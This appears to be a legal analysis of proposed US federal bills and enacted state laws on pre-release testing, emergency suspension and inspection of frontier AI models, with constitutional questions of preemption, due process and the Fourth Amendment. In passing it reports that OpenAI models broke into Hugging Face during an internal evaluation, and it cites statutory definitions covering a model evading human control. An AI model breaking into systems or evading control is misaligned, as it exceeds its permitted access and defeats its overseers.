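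The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, provide materials that could include code, training data and model weights. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in the 2023 executive order. No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these requirements. "Deploy" includes releasing an open-source model but not using a model inside the company.

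The bill sets no pass mark or deadline for the tests. The department would report the risks it found, but the bill does not let it reject a model because of them. It is unclear whether a developer must wait for the results before release. The developer could argue that it complies by joining the program and handing over what the department asks for. The department could answer that a developer has not taken part in a testing program until the test is over. Under the second reading, the developer would have to hold the release until the test ended, however long that took.

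The bill has a similar gap at the start. Its ban on deployment has no separate effective date, but the department gets 90 days to set up the program. Read literally, the bill could stop every covered release during those 90 days because no one could join the program yet. A court would probably avoid that result by holding that the duty to take part begins when the program exists.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, the department would send Congress recommendations for permanent oversight, including possible licensing requirements. The bill would therefore serve partly to gather evidence for a later law with an actual safety standard.

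### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have required large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and obtain a form of outside audit. They would also have had to report critical safety incidents to the government. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have evaluated AI systems and written voluntary standards. Neither account describes a power to delay a release.

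On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor to the draft, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the House. It keeps the public risk plans and outside audits and adds a power to suspend a model in an emergency.

The bill's routine duties would not make a developer wait for approval. The developer would publish a report before or at release, including any catastrophic-risk assessments it had done under its plan. It would choose the risk thresholds and methods, although Commerce would set minimum requirements for the plan. This comes close to compelled testing but leaves the developer considerable control over the tests.

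The largest developers would also hire private evaluators licensed by Commerce and give them access to the records and systems they needed. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The evaluators would report to Commerce at least every six months, so a model could reach the public between reports.

Section 8 of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,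 or a model evading human control. The secretary could act before a public release but would need evidence of imminent danger, so the power would not support a routine 30-day hold on every model.

An order could work as follows:

1. On March 1 the secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
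2. On March 5 the developer asks for a hearing. The department must decide by April 4 and has the burden of supporting its order with adequate evidence.
3. If the department upholds the order on April 4, the provisional order expires on April 11 unless the secretary issues a final order first. Without a request for a hearing, it could have lasted until April 15.
4. A final order issued on April 10 lasts until July 9. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding of imminent risk each time.

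Subsection (l) of the bill would also restrict the government by making this process the only way for a federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would have trouble using those grounds to send another letter like the one to Anthropic. Officials could try to avoid the restriction by giving another reason, such as ordinary diversion to a foreign military, but the clause covers an action based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk.

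### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after an incident. These incidents include a loss of control and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Companies would also have to report them within 15 days and maintain the ability to turn their systems off.

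The department must find that an incident "has occurred," so it could not use this power based only on a test suggesting that a new model was dangerous. The bill also excludes incidents during red-teaming and other structured tests. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

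The revenue test creates another gap by requiring a company to have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase refers to a particular model, a new model could not qualify in its first year. A court might instead count revenue from all the company's covered systems, and the department could revise the definition by rule. Even then, the bill would deal mainly with systems already in use.

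Supporters of the bill quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) argue that no current law guarantees that a company can shut down a dangerous system. The bill would address that problem, but it would not give the government time to test a model before its public release.

### Penalties, court review and status

The four introduced bills also differ in how the government could enforce them and how a company could fight back:

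| Bill | Main penalty | Court review |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Unreported | Unreported |
| Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | No special provision |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Up to $10 million a day for each violation; up to 10 years in prison if willful | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $20 million a day for violating a shutdown order | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order |

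If a bill has no provision for judicial review, a company could normally challenge a final agency decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company contesting an export-control letter mostly lacks that option.

None of the four bills had left committee by the latest available accounts. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The American AI Security Act is before that committee and the Intelligence Committee, and the AI Kill Switch Act is before the House Homeland Security Committee. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) shows no action on the Risk Evaluation Act after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025.

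Bills that do not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, though members can reintroduce them. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a mandatory hold would need President Trump's signature or substantial Republican support. His June order rejected mandatory licensing for the voluntary framework.

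### What a statute would fix

A clear statute would solve the basic problem of authority. Under Justice Jackson's approach in *Youngstown*, an official who followed the statute would be acting with Congress's approval. The government would no longer need to find a foreign customer, call a model scarce or connect every test to a federal purchase. Challenges under the major questions doctrine would also be much weaker.

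But the statute would protect only the power it described. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the FDA could not regulate tobacco products under existing law, despite its broad and explicit power over drugs and medical devices. Congress had dealt with tobacco in other statutes, and the Court would not assume that it had left such an important decision to the FDA. Congress gave the agency that power in 2009. Officials could face a similar objection if they used a law about weapons and cyberattacks to hold back a model for political bias.

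### The nondelegation objection

A developer might also argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power by letting an agency decide which models are too dangerous to release. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may leave decisions to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down federal statutes for lacking one, both times in 1935.

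The Court considered the doctrine again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service for groups that include rural and low-income customers. Congress had not set a rate or a maximum amount, and the challengers argued that this let the agency raise as much as it liked. The Court upheld the system 6 to 3. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress had made clear the policy the FCC must pursue and the limits of its authority, and that it did not also have to set a rate or a maximum.

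That decision makes a successful challenge to a carefully written AI hold unlikely. The FRONTIER Act defines which harms count and requires the danger to be imminent. Its standard is more specific than some the Court has accepted, such as the "public interest" standard for licensing broadcasters. Courts expect more guidance as an agency's power grows, and challengers could dispute the meaning of "imminent" because the bill defines it only as "present or impending." But the secretary would have to explain the finding in writing, and a court could reject an arbitrary final order.

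The American AI Security Act could be more legally vulnerable if its final text did not tie the NSA's recommendations to the weapons and cyber risks under review, because the agency might then be able to demand any change before a release. The Risk Evaluation Act sets no standard for passing, but this matters less as long as the Energy Department cannot reject a model. It would matter much more if the department treated the duty to take part in the program as a duty to make every change it requested.

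In *Consumers' Research*, the Court also accepted the FCC's reliance on a private company to estimate how much money the program needed, because the FCC kept the final say. Under the FRONTIER Act, private evaluators could recommend corrections, but only the commerce secretary could suspend a model. This should help the Act survive a similar challenge.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented and would have enforced stricter limits. A developer would need at least two more votes to win, and would probably have a better chance against a vague statute than against one that named the danger, the agency and the time limit.

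### What a statute would not fix

Even a clear statute would leave open the Fourth Amendment objection to mandatory access and the First Amendment objection to a wait before release. An emergency order also has to satisfy due process, the constitutional requirement of fair procedures.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court let federal inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, before any hearing. The mine owner could ask for temporary relief, officials had to respond within five days, and judicial review was available afterward. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 30 days to decide a hearing request, and courts generally could not review the provisional order until a final order replaced it. If Commerce let the provisional order expire, the developer might lose more than a month without a court ever examining the evidence. A safety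 problem in an AI model may take longer to assess than a hazard at a mine, but Congress could reduce the risk of a successful challenge by requiring a faster first decision.

The bill preserves claims that section 8 itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a developer could argue that a particular provisional order violates its rights. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), courts require a very clear statement from Congress before they conclude that it has barred constitutional claims, so a judge would probably try to read the bill as allowing such a challenge.

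A release hold also would not control everything a developer does before release. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The Risk Evaluation Act's ban would not apply while a model stayed inside the company, although the Act's testing duties could. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, but officials would have to know about the danger before they could issue an order.

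## Could a state require testing before release?

A state legislature could require developers to test their models without permission from Congress. The federal government has only the powers the Constitution grants it, but states have a general authority, called the police power, to pass laws for the health, safety and welfare of their people. The Supreme Court relied on this power in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) to uphold compulsory smallpox vaccination. A state law on frontier models therefore does not need a link to national defense, foreign customers or federal purchases. The major questions doctrine does not apply to it either, because that doctrine concerns powers claimed under acts of Congress.

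The police power belongs to the legislature, so a governor or state agency still needs authority under state law. The First and Fourth Amendments limit states as they limit federal officials. The other main limits are federal statutes, which can override state law, and the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers, but none appears to let state officials test a model or delay its release for a review:

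| Law | Reporting by developers | Testing | State access to models | Release hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Tests the developer has promised to run | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Tests the developer has promised to run | No | No, but large developers must register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Similar to California, with a yearly outside audit | None reported | None reported |

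### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before deploying the model.

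SB 53 does not list any tests that a company must run. Each company chooses its own tests and decides what counts as a dangerous result, but it must run any test it promises in its framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore goes a step beyond the 2023 executive order, which asked only for the results of tests that companies had already run.

A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. Suppose a company drops a test for biological weapons risks from its framework on March 1 and launches a model on March 10. It could argue that it had until March 31 to publish the change. The state attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, could answer that a company must follow its published framework until it publishes a new one. The statute does not clearly resolve this.

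Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new model, so a company can wait until launch to post the summary. The state may learn about some models earlier, because large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

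Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills about the people who audit AI systems on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations." Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called this a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside safety assessments. But the bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require a developer to undergo an audit as a condition of deploying a model. A developer might still choose an audit because a court could consider it as evidence in a later lawsuit over harm from the model.

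AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on bars unregistered auditors from conducting the audits it covers, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The two laws could give California a supply of qualified auditors if it later makes safety audits mandatory.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's SB 53 and uses the same thresholds. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million each. New York also requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches"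 each one. New York's wording should make it easier for the state's attorney general to challenge a vague framework.

New York comes closer than California to putting a condition on release. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The section does not require test results or official approval, and one statement normally lasts two years, so a company needs no new review before each launch. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue.

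State officials could make these duties more demanding. The act lets the office that administers it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements," which could probably include a duty to submit test results before a launch. That wording would only weakly support ordering new tests or holding a model until officials approved it. The office would face much the same objection as a president who used section 705 of the DPA to order new tests.

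New York is also building its own capacity to test models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help officials review companies' frameworks. The act does not require developers to give the center their models, so the center will probably need their consent to test them, as CAISI does. The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

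### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The law otherwise largely follows California's and New York's, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the annual audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

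Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act. That is different from testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the requirement as a move from transparency to outside verification. An auditor might discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, and a company that expects an audit is less likely to skip one. But a yearly audit is not tied to a launch. If a company released a model in February and the auditor began work in October, the public would already have been using the model for eight months.

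### Two bills that would have barred some releases

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the bill's text on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, some of its duties would have begun before a developer started training a model. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model if doing so posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

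SB 1047 would have required a form of testing, but no waiting period or permit. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could have sued if he disagreed. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases. It covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing to train, a threshold that lawmakers later dropped, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, after lawmakers had agreed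 to changes. In 2026 the legislature replaced that text with the current one, so the ban was briefly part of New York law but never took effect. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* noted that the amendments would bring two of the country's largest states close to a single set of rules.

Both governors rejected the release bans for reasons of policy. No court had ruled that a state lacks the power to impose one.

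### Preemption by Congress

Congress could take this power away, because valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can infer preemption if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Implied preemption is currently a weak argument against state testing laws. Congress has not enacted a general law on frontier models, and in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988) the Supreme Court held that leaving a subject unregulated does not preempt state law unless a federal statute shows an intent to preempt. Federal law could still override a particular state requirement, for example if a state required a developer to give model weights to a foreign testing company and the Commerce Department prohibited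 the export.

So far, Congress has not expressly preempted state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act included a three-year preemption of state AI laws. If Congress had enacted the draft that summer and it had covered the Illinois law, the first audits required by that law would have fallen within the three years.

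Congress would also have to word such a provision carefully. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Congress may regulate private companies, or give them a right to operate free of state rules, but it may not order state legislatures not to pass laws. A temporary preemption that gave AI developers such a right would probably be valid. A provision that only told states not to regulate AI would be easier to challenge.

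California has partly prepared for federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true even if the statute did not say so. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This exception could matter if a developer's testing agreement with CAISI counts as a contract and requires the developer to keep the results confidential.

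### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an order on December 11, 2025, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Among other steps, the order created a litigation task force at the Justice Department.

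The order does not itself preempt any state law. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, treaties and "the Laws of the United States," and a president cannot turn a policy preference into one of those laws by signing an order. President George W. Bush once instructed state courts to follow an international court's judgment about foreign prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither Congress nor the treaties involved had given the president that power.

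Government lawyers might cite *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) in reply. The Court struck down a California law requiring insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. The administration could argue that state AI laws similarly interfere with its talks with China. But in *Medellín*, the Court described those cases as narrow and based on a long practice of presidents settling claims with foreign countries. No comparable practice supports overriding a state rule about testing an American company's model.

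Federal agencies could do more than the president alone, because a regulation can preempt state law if Congress has given the agency the necessary power. The order asked the FCC to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and it would have to persuade a court that this includes safety reports about AI models. Since *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

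The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three states' frontier laws. In April 2026 it joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. No court appears to have ruled on that argument, and it would be of little use against a law about catastrophic risks.

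In a private suit filed in July 2026, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people, claiming that it violated the First Amendment. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the ban during the case, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI has appealed. The decision does not establish that states may regulate AI models, but it suggests that developers risk being denied temporary relief if they wait until just before a state law takes effect to challenge it.

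### Interstate commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this a limit on state laws, even when Congress has not acted. This limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops states from favoring local businesses over outside competitors. A testing law that treats all developers alike would avoid that problem, but a developer could still argue that the law reaches too far outside the state or burdens national commerce too heavily.

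*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made both arguments harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farms were. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers bore most of the cost. The Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold the dismissal of the producers' lawsuit, and all nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have large effects in other states.

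Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can strike down even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* kept some form of this test. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Justice Barrett, voted against the producers because she did not think judges could weigh that burden against the moral and health benefits California claimed. A developer could still bring such a challenge, but it would need strong evidence of the burden, and the state would cite the prevention of mass deaths as the benefit.

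A state hold on release would be easiest to defend if it applied only to users in that state. The developer of a hosted model could launch elsewhere and block connections from New York for 30 days. Some New Yorkers would get around the block, but the state could excuse a company that had taken reasonable steps to keep them out. The delay would then be a condition of doing business in New York, much as following California's rule was a condition of selling pork there.

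A developer cannot confine an open-weight model to certain states, so a strict hold in one state could delay the release everywhere. *Ross* does not settle whether that burden would be excessive, because a farmer can send different pork to different states. The developer's case would be stronger if several states imposed holds that could not run at the same time, for example because each required a different final version of the model. A state could reduce the risk by accepting another state's test results or by exempting a developer that has completed a federal review.

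## Is compelled access to a model a search under the Fourth Amendment?

Any federal or state law that compels access to a model has to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures of "persons, houses, papers, and effects." The amendment also protects businesses, though less strongly than it protects people in their homes. If officials forced a developer to let them use or inspect an unreleased model, a court would probably call that a search. The search could still be lawful, but the government would usually need a warrant or have to let the developer contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI model, so the best guides are cases about warehouses, junkyards, hotels and fishing boats.

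### Inspections of business premises

An administrative search is a government inspection made to enforce regulation rather than to investigate a crime. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that San Francisco could not prosecute a tenant for refusing to let a housing inspector into his home without a warrant. The Court extended the rule to businesses the same day in *See v. City of Seattle*. Seattle had fined a man $100 for keeping a fire inspector out of his locked warehouse during a routine citywide check.

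These warrants are easier to get than criminal ones because the inspector does not have to suspect a violation. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector asked to inspect an Idaho electrical and plumbing business. Nobody had complained about the business, but it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to admit the inspector without a warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner, 5 to 3. But Justice White's majority opinion added that a judge could issue a warrant if the agency had picked the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how often it meant to inspect each type of workplace.

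An AI inspection law could work the same way. If the law covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a judge could approve the inspection of a model on that basis, without any evidence that it was dangerous. The judge should refuse if an official had picked the model because its developer had criticized the government.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

The government can inspect businesses in a few industries without a warrant, because anyone who enters those industries knows to expect inspections. The main test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his record of vehicles, which state law required him to keep. He had neither. The officers checked identification numbers from the yard against a police computer and found that he possessed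 stolen vehicles and parts.

The Court upheld the search. It held that a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspecting without a warrant is necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion.

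The U.S. Supreme Court took a much narrower view of the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced immediate arrest and up to six months in jail. By 5 votes to 4, the Court struck down the inspection rule because owners had no opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker examines the demand before an owner can be penalized for refusing it.

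Justice Sotomayor wrote that in 45 years the Court had found only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. She said hotels did not belong with them because running one is not inherently dangerous, and because the rules on hotel licenses, taxes and clean linen resembled those that most businesses follow.

The review that *Patel* requires can be quick and informal. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, a simple written demand, without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Most owners will comply, but if one objects, a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative law judge, rules on the objection.

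Little wrote in *Opinion analysis*, on the legal news site SCOTUSblog, that *Patel* appeared to restrict the exception for closely regulated industries. Lower courts have nonetheless kept applying the exception to industries other than the four listed in *Patel*. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless searches of a massage business and rejected the argument that *Patel* had changed the law there. The list therefore strongly discourages courts from adding industries but does not bar them from doing so.

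### Subpoenas and required reports

Courts are more tolerant when the government demands information than when it sends someone to look for it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the FTC had told salt producers to file further reports on how they were complying with an order to stop unfair methods of competition. The producers called this a "fishing expedition" because the FTC had not accused them of a new violation.

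In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), Justice Jackson, writing for the Court, assumed for the sake of argument that the FTC had demanded information from the companies out of nothing more than "official curiosity," and still ruled for the FTC. An agency may investigate on that basis, and its demand is reasonable if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite, and seeks information reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

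One company warned that if the FTC won, it could make carmakers file reports that included actual automobiles. Jackson answered that the power to demand reports would stop "considerably short" of that. This limit matters for AI because model weights are the company's product, so demanding them is more like demanding an automobile than a description of one. A government lawyer might still call the weights information, because they are a computer file that a company could attach to a report as easily as a spreadsheet.

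### Four demands on a developer

The further a demand moves from documents toward the model itself, the more protection the developer should have:

| Demand | Is it a search? | Likely test | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| File existing test results | At most a mild one | *Morton Salt* | A defined list of results and a way to object |
| Produce internal logs | Yes, in the limited sense that applies to subpoenas | *Morton Salt* and *Patel* | A subpoena naming the logs and dates |
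| Give testers query access | Probably, if the public cannot use that version | *Patel* | A written order with limits and a hearing before penalties |
| Open the weights to inspectors on company premises | Yes | *Barlow's* | A warrant issued under a neutral plan |

A law requiring developers to report the results of any biological weapons tests they had run on their models should survive a Fourth Amendment challenge, provided it says which results it covers. The developer would gather the documents itself, and no official would enter its offices. The Supreme Court accepted a similar standing duty in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), when it rejected banks' Fourth Amendment objection to reporting certain large cash transactions, although the government had no particular transaction in mind. A demand for "all information about safety" would be easier to attack as indefinite.

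The government might require developers to produce internal logs, which could record how a model behaved in training, what employees asked it to do, or what customers typed. A subpoena for the logs of one model's cyberattack tests in June would probably be valid, but a duty to send the government every log every month would be much more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge.

New York City passed a similar ordinance in 2018, requiring home-rental companies to hand over monthly data on all their listings in the city, including hosts' names and addresses. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal district judge blocked the ordinance before it took effect. He found that the companies had their own Fourth Amendment interest in records about their customers, and that taking so many records without any particular reason or chance for review was probably unreasonable. The decision was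 preliminary, and the city narrowed its law in a settlement the next year.

*Airbnb* and *Shultz* are hard to reconcile, since both involved regular reports from businesses about their customers. The amount and sensitivity of the data probably explain much of the difference in outcome. Test results are fewer and reveal little about individuals, so *Shultz* is the closer comparison. Customer logs look more like Airbnb's records, and customers may have their own privacy rights in what they typed. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant for a week of a person's phone location records, even though a phone company keeps them.

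An administrative search must also have a main purpose other than ordinary crime control. Officials who read logs to see whether a model's safeguards work would meet that condition. If they mainly wanted to identify customers who had asked about explosives, they would be investigating crimes and would need ordinary criminal process. An otherwise proper inspection might still turn up evidence of a crime, and the Court in *Burger* did not object to that.

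Government testers could send prompts to a model over the internet without seeing its weights or entering a building. If the model is already on public sale, officials can buy a subscription and test it like any other customer, and doing so is not a search. Justice White wrote in *Barlow's* that an inspector may observe without a warrant what the public can observe. A developer whose terms of service prohibit such tests might have a claim for breach of contract, but not one under the Fourth Amendment.

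An unreleased model and a version with its safeguards removed are different because the developer keeps both from the public. The government could argue that its testers read only answers written for them, never look at the company's papers, and don't physically enter anything. But the testers would be using private property, over the owner's objection, to learn what the owner has kept secret. In the Los Angeles hotel case, the Ninth Circuit found a search because the records were the hotel's property and the hotel had a right to keep others from prying into them. A developer could make the same argument about a model.

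Which test would apply is less certain. *Morton Salt* concerned written reports, and Jackson's remark about automobiles suggests that the case's standard would not be enough to justify a demand to use the product. *Patel* fits better. Under it, an agency might issue an order naming the model, the dates, the subjects of the tests and a limit on the testers' computing power. The developer could then object that the order went beyond the statute, and no penalty would start until a neutral decision-maker had ruled.

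A law giving officials a constant live view of how a developer uses its own models would be harder to justify than one requiring a month of testing. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing v. Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit struck down a rule that made charter fishing boats carry tracking devices at their owners' expense and report their location around the clock. The court held that Congress had not authorized the rule and that the department had not properly addressed objections to it, including those about privacy. It also thought the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, but did not base its decision on that. Developers could raise the same Fourth Amendment objection to constant monitoring.

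If inspectors entered a data center to examine a model's weights, the warehouse and workplace cases would apply directly. Without consent or an emergency, the inspectors would need a warrant or an equivalent procedure. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act mentions inspections of premises and property, but it could not authorize a forced entry that the Constitution forbids.

The warrant should also specify what inspectors may do. Checking that a file of weights matches the version a company has reported is the least intrusive step. Running experiments on the weights is more intrusive, and taking a copy is the most, since anyone who has the copy can run the model. Whether copying is also a "seizure" is unsettled. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Court held that a police officer did not seize a stereo by writing down its serial number. The government could argue that copying data is also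 just recording information. The developer would answer that a copy of the weights, unlike a serial number without its stereo, is as useful as the original. A law could largely avoid this dispute by requiring inspectors to work on the company's machines and leave without a copy.

### Penalties, emergencies and orders to preserve evidence

A developer's right to object means little if ruinous fines can build up before a judge hears the objection. The Risk Evaluation Act sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, so a developer that refused access and lost in court 60 days later could owe $60 million. *Patel* requires review before penalties, so a court would probably have to suspend the fines while it considered a serious objection. Jackson wrote in *Morton Salt* that courts might not be powerless if an agency let penalties pile up while avoiding a ruling. It would be safer for Congress to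 write the suspension into the law.

Officials can also protect evidence while precompliance review is pending. In *Patel*, Sotomayor suggested that an officer who reasonably suspected a hotel owner of planning to alter the guest register could guard it until a hearing. The comparable step for AI is an order not to delete or alter a model. That reasoning would not support an order against releasing the model, because a release leaves the evidence intact.

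Officials can search without a warrant in an emergency, such as when they have good reason to think that thieves are about to copy the weights of a dangerous model. The usual reason for pre-release testing, that nobody yet knows whether a model is dangerous, is not an emergency.

A developer also would not have to refuse an inspector before suing. The Los Angeles hotel owners challenged the rule itself, and the Court confirmed that the Fourth Amendment allows such "facial" challenges. A facial challenge is less likely to succeed if the statute is too vague for a judge to tell what searches it allows.

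### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

If frontier AI were a closely regulated industry, the government could compel access to a model without a warrant or a prior hearing, provided it met the three conditions in *Burger*. The argument for that status is currently weak, because federal testing is voluntary and none of the state laws on frontier models gives developers reason to expect government inspectors. In *Barlow's*, the Court found that decades of federal rules on wages and hours had not given American businesses as a whole reason to expect safety inspections.

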